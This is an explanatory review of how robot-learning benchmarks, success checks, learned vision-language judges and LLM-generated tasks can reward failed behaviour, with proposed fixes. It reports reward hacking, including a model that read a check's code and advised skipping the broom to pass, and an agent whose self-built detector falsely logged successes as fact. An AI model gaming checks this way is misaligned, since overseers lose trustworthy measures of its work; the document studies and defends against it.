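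The 61 defects are deliberately constructed situations, so Song and colleagues also tested how often real policies reach them. They repaired the checks and scored the same attempts by published policies with both versions. On RoboTwin, where they ran all 50 tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of the verdicts changed, depending on the policy. One policy's success rate fell from 46.2% under the original checks to 42.3% under the repaired ones, and about a tenth of its original successes were false. The largest share of changed verdicts was 9.1%, on RoboDojo, but that is ten attempts out of 110, all on tasks in which the audit had found a defect. The ranking of the policies did not change on any of the three benchmarks.

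Chen and colleagues found reversed rankings on individual tasks. They list 22 bugs in seven benchmarks. Nine are mismatches between the instruction, the check and the demonstrations, six spoil the starting scene or the instruction given to the policy, and seven prevent a fair rerun of the same test. They count permissive checks, such as the one for the bottle, among four design limitations rather than bugs, because those checks work as their programmers intended.

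Some bugs make the scores on the affected tasks almost meaningless. In a RoboCasa task of moving drinkware from one counter to another, the scene setup program could choose the same counter as both start and destination, so the task counted as complete before the robot moved. Fixing this bug lowered one policy's success rate on the task from 20% to 0%. In LIBERO-PRO, one instruction was to turn a stove on, but the success check required the stove to be off, because the software took the instruction from an outdated file name. Fixing that benchmark's bugs raised a policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%.

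Both audits tested policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Training never rewarded these policies for passing the checks, so their false successes were mostly accidental. A reward search optimises for passing the check, so it would probably produce false successes more often, although neither audit measured this.

People wrote and tested most of these checks. RoboTwin, for instance, uses a test scene only if a scripted expert passes the check in it. This shows that the check accepts one correct way of doing the task, but not whether it rejects half-finished attempts or accepts other correct ways.

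### What two people thought of high-scoring policies

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares benchmark scores with human judgment. Two of its authors watched 257 video clips of simulated robots from 22 tasks, each showing one attempt by a policy that a reward search had produced. They rated on five-point scales how fully the robot completed the task and how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected a robot to do the task. They saw the clips in random order and weren't told which method had produced each one. Each clip's benchmark score was for the same attempt shown in the clip.

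The table gives the average score and completion rating, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rank correlation is 1 when the scores and ratings put the clips in the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Clips | Benchmark score | Human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
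| Assistax (care of a patient) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The agreement on Meta-World is good, even though that benchmark passes an attempt based on a single step. On HumanoidBench, the policies scored much better than they looked. Nine of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural (a naturalness rating of 2 or less). Across the whole benchmark, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters gave all 73 with high confidence.

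A strange gait might come from the learning algorithm instead of the score. To rule this out, the researchers wrote the controllers that hop while facing backwards or rock in place. Since these controllers involved no learning, their high scores must result from how the score is defined. For walking, the reference reward multiplies terms for upright posture, forward speed and low effort, all of which a robot can satisfy without taking a step.

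On HumanoidBench, five of the seven methods compared used this same reference reward as the fitness score for ranking their candidate rewards. Their searches therefore selected for any behaviour that it scored highly, including flailing.

The low correlation on HumanoidBench is unreliable because nearly all the ratings there are near the bottom of the scale and barely vary. The study also includes only two tasks from that benchmark. On Assistax the disagreement runs in the opposite direction, and the raters may have been wrong, because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the patient. Models that judge robots from images have the same difficulty.

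Both raters knew what the study was about and knew the tasks better than most people would. They agreed well about completion, with a rank correlation of 0.83 over the 24 clips both rated, but less well about naturalness, with 0.54 over 17 clips. A larger panel could shift these numbers, but it probably still wouldn't regard a backwards hop as walking. Across all four benchmarks, only 11 of the 75 clips with a high completion rating had a low naturalness rating, so the problem is concentrated in certain tasks.

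### What an agent learns from reading the check

An agent that can read the success check can look for its gaps deliberately. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?*, using RoboDojo, a benchmark for a two-armed robot. In their system, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra writes the programs that control the robot. After each batch of attempts, a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, revises a library of reusable code and notes that GPT-6 Astra consults. The library is revised over five rounds on five arrangements of the scene, then tested on 20 new arrangements per task.

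Huang and colleagues ran two versions of the system. In one, the revising model learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. In the other, it also read the code of the success check and the partial scores. In 16 of the 25 tasks, the check and the instruction disagreed, usually because the check tested for something the instruction left out. For these 16 tasks, they wrote new checks that test only what the instruction requires, and judged every attempt by both the old and the new checks.

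| Tasks and check | Learned from success alone | Also read the check |
|---|---|---|
| 16 mismatched tasks, original check | 27.8% | 51.6% |
| 16 mismatched tasks, rewritten check | 47.2% | 45.0% |
| 9 matching tasks, original check | 83.3% | 80.6% |

Reading the success check nearly doubled the success rate on tasks where the check didn't match the instruction, but the advantage disappeared when the same attempts were scored with the rewritten checks. Reading the check didn't help on tasks where the two matched.

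However, most of that advantage did not come from cheating. Under the rewritten checks, the library that had learned from success alone rose from 89 successes in 320 attempts to 151, while the other fell only from 165 to 144. The larger change therefore came from attempts that had followed the instruction but failed for breaking an unstated rule. Three tasks account for 53 of the 64 attempts that gained credit. In one, the robot has to press red buttons as many times as some cards show and then press a blue button to confirm, but the original check required a blue press after each of two groups of red presses. The model that read the code learned this and passed all 20 tests, but it passed none under the rewritten check, which allows one blue press.

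One task does show an exploit. The instruction is to pick up a broom, hand it to the other hand and sweep blocks into a dustpan. The check tested where the blocks and the broom ended up, but not whether the robot had lifted the broom. After reading the check, the model wrote a note for the library that said "do NOT pick up, hand over or sweep with the broom" and recommended carrying the blocks to the dustpan by hand. With this library, the robot passed 17 of 20 tests under the original check and 12 under the rewritten one, which requires the robot to lift the broom.

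Reading the code also changed the kind of lesson the model recorded. In a sample of ten libraries from each version, the model that could see the check cited its code in 19 of 55 notes. The other model cited it in none of its 53 notes and more often described physical causes, such as fingers still half closed when the robot tried to grasp. When Huang and colleagues merged each set of libraries and applied it to ten new tasks, the robot succeeded in 80 of 200 attempts with the library learned from success alone, 71 with the one learned from the check, and 65 with no library.

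These results depend on the rewritten checks, which Huang and colleagues wrote themselves. They examined by hand every attempt whose verdict changed and found no mistakes by the new code, but no outsider has reviewed that code. The figures for single tasks are also rough, because each task had only 20 test attempts. The system writes control programs, whereas Eureka writes rewards. The results are still relevant to a system such as AnyTask, because a model that can see the check while writing rewards is likely to build the check's unstated rules into them.

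If the instruction is incomplete, hiding the check can keep a model from learning what the task requires. Without the code, the model never found the rule about the blue button, because a failed attempt gave no hint of it. Li, Luo and colleagues report a related problem in OpenRUA, a system whose agents write robot programs. In about a quarter of the failed attempts its developers analysed, the check contained a condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

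### When one model writes both the task and the check

A separate success check protects against a faulty reward only if it doesn't share the fault. In many automated systems, such as AnyTask, language models write the task, the check and the reward. In *Scaling Up and Distilling Down*, a 2023 system for collecting robot demonstrations, a language model splits a task into steps and writes the code that decides whether each step succeeded.

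If a model misunderstands a task, it can repeat the mistake in every part of the task it writes. GPT-4 misread the hinge of RoboGen's folding chair, for example. If it had also written a success check, the check would probably have tested the hinge angle under the same assumption. The robot would have unfolded the chair, and both the reward and the check would have counted the chair as folded.

In an ideal case, the reward and the success check have different writers, who each misread 5% of tasks and whose errors are independent. Both writers would misread the same task 0.25% of the time, and even then they might make different mistakes. If both programs come from a single reading, they are wrong together in 5% of tasks, and the scores don't show which ones.

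An obvious remedy is to have a separate person or model write the check from the task description alone, before anyone writes a reward. The check is then frozen, so neither the model that writes rewards nor the program that trains policies can change it. This prevents a model from quietly loosening the check in response to a low success rate. Keeping the check's code out of the reward writer's prompt removes the cause of the advice about the broom. Huang and colleagues describe a system called RATs that comes close to this. Its verifier can read the formal goal and the simulator's true state, which the system hides from the model that writes the robot's program.

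SimAudit gives some evidence that separating the proposing of defects from their review helps. One agent proposed defects and confirmed 183 of them by running code, but a reviewer that saw only pictures rejected about two thirds of those. On RoboTwin, the most common reason for rejection was that the agent had caused the problem itself by placing an object where it could never come to rest. Human annotators examined 50 of the rejected cases and found no real defects.

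A frozen check has to be correct, because any error in it lasts for the whole search. Song and colleagues tested their repaired checks on 1,233 attempts by scripted experts, which the checks had to pass, and on the situations that had exposed the original defects. The second test matters more for a reward search because it consists of wrong behaviour that somebody has already thought of. On average, the audit took 18 minutes and cost 78 cents in model calls per task, which is little compared with training 80 policies. If a defect turns up later, it is sensible to issue a new version of the check and rescore all the saved attempts, because scores from two versions are not comparable.

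Using a separate writer helps less when that writer is another copy of the same model, since both copies may read an ambiguous phrase the same way. It also doesn't help when the task description leaves out the goal. *Encore* (2026), which describes agents that write robot programs from a few demonstrations, gives the example of a RoboDojo instruction to build a tower from wooden blocks and boards. Without demonstrations, none of the agents' programs succeeded on the RoboDojo tasks they tried. The original check for the tower accepted only one arrangement of the eight parts, on six levels. When Huang and colleagues rewrote the check, they had to decide for themselves what counts as a tower, and they accepted any connected stack of all eight parts at least four levels high.

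## Vision-language models and learned reward models as judges

A coded check reads exact positions and contacts from the simulator's state, and someone has to write its conditions for each task. A learned judge takes camera images and an instruction and returns a verdict or a score. It needs no simulator state or task-specific conditions, so it also works on a real robot, where no program can look up exactly where an object is. But it can use only what the camera shows and what it learned to detect in training, and a policy trained on its scores can learn to exploit whatever it misses.

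### From pictures to a reward

The simplest learned judge is a general vision-language model that answers a question. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed such models the last frame of an attempt and asked whether the task had succeeded. For two open models, they counted the attempt as a success if "Yes" was at least as probable as "No".

Learned reward models do a similar job after further training on robot videos. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied several. Robometer takes eight frames and the instruction, and estimates the probability that the task has succeeded by the last frame. RoboReward-8B grades the attempt from 1, for no progress, to 5, for a result that meets every requirement. The training program can give such a score as a reward once, at the end of the attempt. Robometer's developers published a different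 method, which gives a reward at every step equal to the estimated progress minus a time penalty, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had to create failures to train RoboReward-8B, because public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. They changed the instructions paired with videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was finished. In simulation, a model trained to predict progress worked almost as well as the true reward, while one trained to predict only success or failure did much worse.

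The robot hand that hovered between the camera and the object came from an early experiment of this kind, in which the judges were people. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on people's comparisons of short video clips, then trained policies on the model's scores. The hand looked as if it were grasping the object and the evaluators approved, so the reward model learned to reward the appearance of a grasp. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

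### Scattered errors and concentrated errors

A judge that rejects successful attempts slows learning by withholding rewards the robot earned. A judge can also reward failed attempts, and the harm then depends on which failures it accepts.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and a judge gives a reward of 1 to 77% of successes and 23% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, it rewards about 39 successes and 219 failures, so 85% of the rewards go to failures. If the judge accepts every kind of failure equally often, training can still work, because a success earns 0.77 on average and a failure 0.23. Now suppose the judge is equally accurate, but all 219 false acceptances are of one kind of failure that it always accepts, such as holding the object just above its target. That behaviour earns 1 every time, more than success does on average, so training will favour it.

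Guan and colleagues tested how much it matters that a judge's errors are tied to particular situations. They shuffled the judge's acceptances among attempts with the same true outcome, which kept the number of errors but broke that link. In eight combinations of judge, task and camera, they trained a simple controller on the attempts selected by the original and by the shuffled acceptances. The effects varied, and several comparisons were inconclusive. However, the controller had only a few adjustable settings, so it had less room to exploit errors than a large neural network has.

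### How often judges are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests 13 judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. Three quarters of the failures were not staged. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. A judge that accepts every attempt scores 0.5.

The best judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, getting roughly one verdict in four wrong. Judges did better when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved, and worse when it depended on contact. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully inserted. That detail may take up only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace. The panel didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

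On this test, all five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, and RoboReward-8B scored 0.62. *I-FailSense* (Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the five and reported 90% accuracy, measured on the type of error the judge was trained on and in the simulated environment that supplied its training data. In the tests by Navasardyan and colleagues, it scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

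In *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a vision-language model to watch generated robot programs run, locate the step that failed and diagnose the cause for the model that wrote the code. They also tested this judge on 130 recorded attempts. By Li, Luo and colleagues' reading of the published results, it accepted 61 of 101 failures. Combined with the reported accuracy of 43.1%, that count implies that it accepted 16 of the 29 successes, so it accepted failures at a slightly higher rate than successes.

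These errors did limited damage in RoboTwin 2.0 because the model that repaired the code also received a log of which runs had succeeded in the simulator. The two kinds of feedback together raised the average success rate on ten tasks from 62.1% to 71.3%. Results can be much worse without an independent signal. Li, Luo and colleagues report that a coding agent built its own success detector and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The detector reported success on 699 later attempts and was wrong on 91% of them. The agent also ended each attempt based on the detector's verdict and stored that verdict in its memory as fact. That run scored 4.6%, while two other runs with the same setup scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

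Li, Luo and colleagues find that, where studies report the direction of the errors, learned judges tend to accept failures. A stricter instruction can reduce this. On recordings of a robot placing a can, one judge wrongly accepted 26.1% of failures. After researchers tuned its instruction, it accepted none, but it then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

### Training against a judge that confuses two drawers

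FailBench tests judges on finished recordings, while Luo and colleagues examined what happens when a policy trains on a judge's scores. In their main task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot fails the task but opens the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. The simulator's state, which the judge never sees, determines the outcome.

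The policy was a diffusion policy, a neural network that refines random noise step by step into a sequence of movements. Before reinforcement learning, it opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made the wrong-object error in 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 attempts, and Luo and colleagues then tested the trained policy on 512 fixed starting situations. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

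| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its developers' recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer on corrected images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

The 1.6-point increase under the simulator's signal could be due to chance, while success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five Robometer runs. The task, starting policy and training method were the same, so the reward must have caused the difference.

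The error also carried over to hardware. Luo and colleagues ran the policies on a real Franka arm without further training, with 120 trials for the starting policy and 120 for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before reinforcement learning to 24.2% with Robometer, but only to 10.0% with the simulator's signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's signal.

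Robometer would have seemed a good reward to anyone who watched only the success rate. It would also have passed the usual accuracy test, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 on the starting policy's attempts, but only 0.54 when Luo and colleagues compared successes with wrong-object failures alone.

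Another study began with a policy already trained on these reward models, in a different drawer layout. Robometer's overall AUROC was 0.81, but its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.37, so it usually scored wrong-drawer failures above successes. Training on Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a reward based on the simulator's state raised success by 13.3 points without raising wrong-object failures.

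The overall figure hides the problem because it is a weighted average:

$$A = \lambda A_W + (1-\lambda) A_N$$

Here $A_W$ is the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures, $A_N$ is the AUROC for successes against all other failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. In the study with the overall AUROC of 0.81, a quarter of the failures were wrong-object failures, and Robometer easily separated the rest from successes, with $A_N = 0.96$. The formula gives 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.75 × 0.96 ≈ 0.81, an average dominated by the easy failures.

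Robometer seems to recognise the type of task but not the object named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the drawer in the instruction to the upper one, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle drawer.

### Why success and wrong-object failures grew together

Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy gives each possible attempt $\tau$ a probability

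$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the attempt's reward. Attempts with higher scores become more common, and a smaller penalty strengthens the effect. When training changes the policy only slightly, the share $p(c)$ of any outcome $c$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]$$

Training makes an outcome more common if its average score is higher than the average over all attempts. On the drawer task, Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes scored about 0.3 above the overall average, so training replaced ordinary failures with both. Opening the wrong drawer scored slightly lower than opening the right one, but it only had to score higher than the policy's usual outcome, which was opening nothing.

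With stronger optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In the study where Robometer tended to prefer the wrong drawer, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried a training method that left the network unchanged and learned only which of 24 fixed noise inputs to give it. In two of these runs, the policy settled on the highest-scoring inputs, wrong-object failures came to dominate, and success fell. A rising success rate early in training therefore doesn't guarantee that more training will be safe.

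The rule's predictions were also correct on a second task, stacking a red cube placed next to a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores for those two outcomes. In one arrangement Robometer gave decoy stacks an average of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase the error. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements Luo and colleagues predicted no increase, and decoy stacks fell to zero while success reached 88% and 84%.

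### Testing and repairing the judge before training

This suggests a test that researchers can run before training. They run the starting policy a few hundred times, sort the attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and score them all with the judge. If the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they would replace, training should increase them. The test's predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues applied it, although they made two of those predictions after training. It took 120 to 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of one training run. However, someone has to name the failure in advance, and the researchers chose tasks with an obvious wrong object.

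They also repaired the reward without labelling any attempts. After each attempt, their program copied the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, and rendered the images again for Robometer to score. An attempt that had opened only the upper drawer now looked as if it had opened nothing, and its average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward produced almost the same results as training on the simulator's own signal. On the stacking task, it eliminated decoy stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%.

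Simpler repairs failed. One gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved, but successful attempts also nudged the other drawers, so they lost their reward. Another subtracted the score that Robometer gave when the instruction named the upper drawer, but the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Training more gently only made the error grow more slowly.

The repair that worked needs a simulator that can move objects back and render the scene again. A real robot can't do that after each attempt. However, the policies that Luo and colleagues trained this way in simulation also did well on the real arm, with 10.8% wrong-object failures. The repair also depends on the instruction naming every object that ought to move. If opening a drawer requires moving a box out of the way first, the corrected images would show the box back in front of the open drawer.

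### When fewer failures are harder to detect

A judge's error rate can change even when nobody trains on its verdicts. Guan and colleagues simulated an arm that places a cube in a tray with a low rim. They studied a failure they call a hover, in which the gripper still holds the cube above the floor of the tray. The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, an open vision-language model, and its view came from a low camera in front, where the rim can hide the gap under the cube.

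The controller was a script with a few adjustable settings, such as the height at which to release the cube. In each round the researchers ran it 100 times, kept the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, and refitted the settings to those. The judge had no influence on training. The researchers also ran a version that never learned and one that refitted its settings to all attempts, including failures. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions.

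| Measure | No learning | Refitted to all attempts | Refitted to successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers the judge accepted | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
| Accepted hovers, out of all attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |

Learning from true successes made the robot much better, and fewer bad attempts got past the judge overall. But the judge missed half of the remaining hovers, up from less than a third. After learning from successes, 53% of hovers were below the rim, where the camera couldn't expose them, compared with 31% without learning. In a separate test with cubes deliberately placed at both heights, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

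Part of this shift comes from the controller's release probability, which could never exceed 98%. About 2% of attempts therefore kept hold of the cube however much the controller learned. Those attempts used the same height settings as the successful releases, and those settings were probably low. Refitting to all attempts didn't improve success but accounts for 10.3 of the 18.9 points by which the accepted share rose. A different kind of policy might not leave the same failures, and the 50% is based on only 175 hovers.

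Still, the result shows how a judge can pass a test and then fail in use. Guan and colleagues first tested the judge on a prepared set of end states. With this task and camera, it accepted none of the failures, because every prepared hover was above the rim. When they later used the judge to select the attempts the controller learned from, hovers made up 81% of the failures it accepted.

This also limits the test proposed by Luo and colleagues, because its result depends on how finely the failures are sorted. Without learning, the judge accepted 31% of all hovers but 86% of those below the rim. Testing all hovers together could suggest that they earn too little reward to spread, even though the low ones earn enough.

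### Real robots that improved under a learned judge

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence for learned judges. They used reinforcement learning on a real arm to improve a policy already trained on demonstrations, with a reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
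| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward-8B had not seen either task in training and needed no human labels for them. With 20 trials, a gap as large as the one between 50% and 75% would appear by chance about one time in five if the two policies were equally good, so the judge may have been nearly as useful as the person. The gain from 5% to 50% is too large to attribute to chance.

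Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate judges trained better policies. Across several versions of a judge in simulation, accuracy on held-out recordings had a correlation of 0.83 with the resulting policies' success. But an accurate judge can still teach a policy a particular mistake. In the drawer experiments, RoboReward-8B increased wrong-object failures by 11.6 points, even though it was the most accurate of 22 models in the test that Lee and colleagues designed.

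The two sets of results are compatible. Success rose under RoboReward-8B in both, and Lee and colleagues' main results give only success rates, which can't show whether one kind of failure became more common among the failed attempts. Lee and colleagues also trained the judge on videos with altered instructions, partly to make its judgments depend on the instruction, but that apparently wasn't enough to make it distinguish two drawers in one cabinet. Luo and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

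### When is a judge safe to optimise against?

None of these studies shows that a judge stays reliable however long a policy trains on it, but they do suggest what lowers the risk. Most basically, the images must show the evidence. A judge cannot detect a gap that the rim hides, though it may still pick the wrong drawer even when it sees the drawers clearly. Enlarging the relevant part of the image helps a little. When Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the region needed to judge the outcome and cropped the images to it, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Most of the gains came in scenes where the deciding object was small, and on assembly tasks it still scored only 0.59.

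More cameras help if one of them shows the failure. In Guan and colleagues' prepared scenes, judges wrongly accepted cubes behind the goal mostly from the low front camera, and hovers mostly from an oblique one. Requiring a pass from both views should catch many cubes behind the goal, but it may miss a low hover because the oblique view is also weak on hovers. Giving one model more pictures without requiring agreement between views may not help at all. The judge in *I-FailSense* was 90% accurate with one camera and 88% with two.

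Measurements of the robot's state can resolve what an image leaves unclear. A real gripper can measure the distance between its fingers, which is often enough to tell whether it still holds the cube, so a reward could require both an open gripper and a pass from the judge. Images alone may not be enough even when the judge reads them correctly. Some of the judges that Guan and colleagues questioned described the gripper as still holding the cube but passed the attempt anyway.

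In simulation, a small classifier trained on true outcomes can also supply the missing information. Luo and colleagues fitted one to 384 labelled attempts at the drawer task, and using it in training raised success without raising wrong-object failures. Scoring every attempt in one training run would have taken 5,040 labels.

Combining several judges in an ensemble helps only when they make different mistakes. The 13 judges tested by Navasardyan and colleagues often erred on different attempts, but a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best single judge in that comparison, and only 0.55 on assembly. On the drawer task, Robometer and RoboReward-8B both scored wrong-object failures higher than the average attempt. RoboReward-8B gave these failures 0.95 on average, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging the two judges' scores would give 0.78 for wrong-object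 failures and 0.56 for all attempts, so training on the average should still make these failures more common.

A judge also needs to be retested as the policy changes, against an outcome measure that doesn't come from the judge. Random spot checks become less useful as the policy improves. In Guan and colleagues' best condition, fewer than one accepted attempt in 100 was a hover, so a person who reviewed 50 of them at random would probably see none. They recommend deliberately testing cases near the boundary between success and failure, such as a cube held just below the rim, and reporting both how many failures the judge accepts overall and what share of the remaining failures that is.

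## Generated tasks that are impossible, trivial or mean something else

Success checks and learned judges grade attempts at a task, but the task itself can be flawed. Language models can generate hundreds of practice tasks for a robot. Some require a motion the robot can't make, some are complete before the robot moves, and some have code that rewards something different from what the instruction describes.

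### What a model writes when it generates a task

Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *GENSIM*, had GPT-4 write tabletop tasks for a simulated arm with a suction gripper. GPT-4 first proposes a name, a short description and a list of objects from a fixed library. It then writes a program that places the objects in the scene and adds a list of goals. In one example in the paper, the robot must insert four coloured L-shaped pieces into fixtures of matching colours. The program adds one goal per piece, which contains the piece, its target position, a quarter of the total reward and an instruction that names the colour.

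The simulator gives reward by comparing the scene with the goal entry, a scripted expert uses the same entry to work out where to pick and place, and a policy later trains on the entry's instruction. The expert uses only the entry's positions, so it will demonstrate what they describe even if the instruction describes something else.

GenSim starts from ten tasks written by people. It stores each accepted task in a library, and GPT-4 takes examples from the library when it writes the next one. Other systems have the model write more. RoboGen and AnyTask add a reward function, and *FATE* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also treats the settings of the planner and the learning algorithm as part of the task.

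### Three questions about a generated task

Li, Luo and colleagues group the filters for such tasks by whether they check that the generated world runs, that a robot can complete the task, or that completing it means what the designer intended.

Running a generated task's code shows only whether the code runs. In Eurekaverse, GPT-4o writes terrain for a robot to practise on, and a program runs the code for each terrain and checks the terrain's height against two rules of thumb. More than half of the terrains pass.

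A successful attempt shows that a robot can do the task as coded, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that the task is impossible. The hardest test is whether the code matches the intended task, because it requires a source for the intended meaning other than the code itself.

GenSim checks the syntax of each generated task's code, runs it, and has the scripted expert attempt the task. The expert must reach every subgoal and collect the full reward. GPT-4 then judges three times whether the task is interesting and whether the code matches the description, and the task enters the library only if the answers agree. A person can also watch a video of the result.

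In one printed example, the proposed task was to move L-shaped pieces into new fixtures so that the colours ran red, blue, green and yellow from left to right. One of GPT-4's two printed answers rejected the task because it resembled an existing one. The other pointed out that the code placed the fixtures at random and listed the goals by colour, so nothing ensured the left-to-right order. Querying the model more than once can therefore catch errors that a single answer might miss, but three answers from one model can still share a misunderstanding.

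### Goals that no robot can reach

The simplest impossible task has a target outside the arm's reach. *FACTORSIM* (Sun, Harini and colleagues, 2024), a system that generates simulations in small steps, guards against this with a prompt that limits targets to positions between 0.25 and 0.75 metres along one axis of the table, within 0.5 metres of the centre along the other, and no more than 0.3 metres up.

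Most impossible goals are less obvious than that. In one GenSim task, the robot has to put blocks in bowls and then stack the bowls by size, but GPT-4 wrote no code for stacking the bowls, and the benchmark's motions couldn't have stacked them anyway. Another task requires the robot to lift a ball over a wall with a spatula. GPT-4 also made objects too large to stack. Sun and colleagues found containers too small for their contents, and scenes without an object of the colour the task required.

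Building the finished state directly can catch some of these faults. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu et al., 2026), a survey, describes a system named RoboPlayground that places the objects in their goal configuration, lets the physics settle, and repairs the code if the success check fails. This catches a tower that can't stand or a container that can't hold its contents, but it doesn't prove that the robot can reach that state. A ball inside a sealed box would pass, although no gripper could have put it in.

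### Goals that are already true or come true by accident

In RoboGen, one window was already open and one pair of eyeglasses already unfolded before the robot moved, so both tasks were complete from the start. This fault can also affect only some attempts. If the task is to move a block to the left half of the table and the reset program places the block at random anywhere on the table, the success check passes at the start of about half the attempts. Running the check after many resets, once the objects have settled and before the robot moves, detects both versions of the fault and takes almost no compute.

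Chance can complete a goal as well. Suppose the task is to put a ball in a particular dent in a tray, and a ball dropped anywhere on the tray rolls into that dent 5% of the time. A filter that accepts a task after a single success in up to 50 attempts would accept this one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

Sun and colleagues use a stricter rule, which counts a task as completed only if a scripted solver collects 99% of the total reward in half of its attempts. With a 5% chance of success on each of ten attempts, the solver would pass about 6 times in 100,000.

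A robot can also meet a goal by knocking things over, especially when the goal is to remove something. If the task is to clear the cups from a shelf and the check requires only that no cup remains there, the robot can sweep them onto the floor. The learning algorithm will probably find the sweep first, because it takes less precision than grasping. Requiring the cups to stand upright on a table would rule it out.

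Running a controller that doesn't move and another that moves at random would expose many of these tasks. If either passes the check often, something is probably wrong. But a random arm may hit a large button now and then, and pressing one is a legitimate task for a beginner, so a person should review such cases before anyone discards them.

### Instructions that contradict the code

In one of GenSim's tasks, the instructions are to put each coloured cylinder on the stand of the same colour, but the goals in the code are to stack as many cylinders as possible on one block. Wang, Ling and colleagues point out that their automatic measures miss this kind of fault. The scripted expert stacks the cylinders and collects the full reward, so the program records the task as working.

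A task whose code they print in full has the same problem. The instruction is to build a pyramid in each of four zones, with red, blue, green and yellow blocks in sequence from bottom to top. The goals instead put the red, blue and green blocks side by side on the bottom layer and a yellow block above the red and the blue, leaving two of the pyramid's six positions empty. A robot that followed the instruction would miss some of the targets.

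Weaker models make stranger versions of the mistake. A fine-tuned GPT-3 wrote a task whose instruction is to put a cylinder in the red container. Its code picks the three containers' colours from every colour except red, so the task is impossible as worded, but the code would reward putting the cylinder in any of them.

The effect of a mismatch depends on the training. A policy that learns one task can ignore the instruction because it always receives the same kind. A policy that learns many tasks associates the wrong words with a motion, which may conflict with correct examples elsewhere. Wang, Ling and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't measure the effect.

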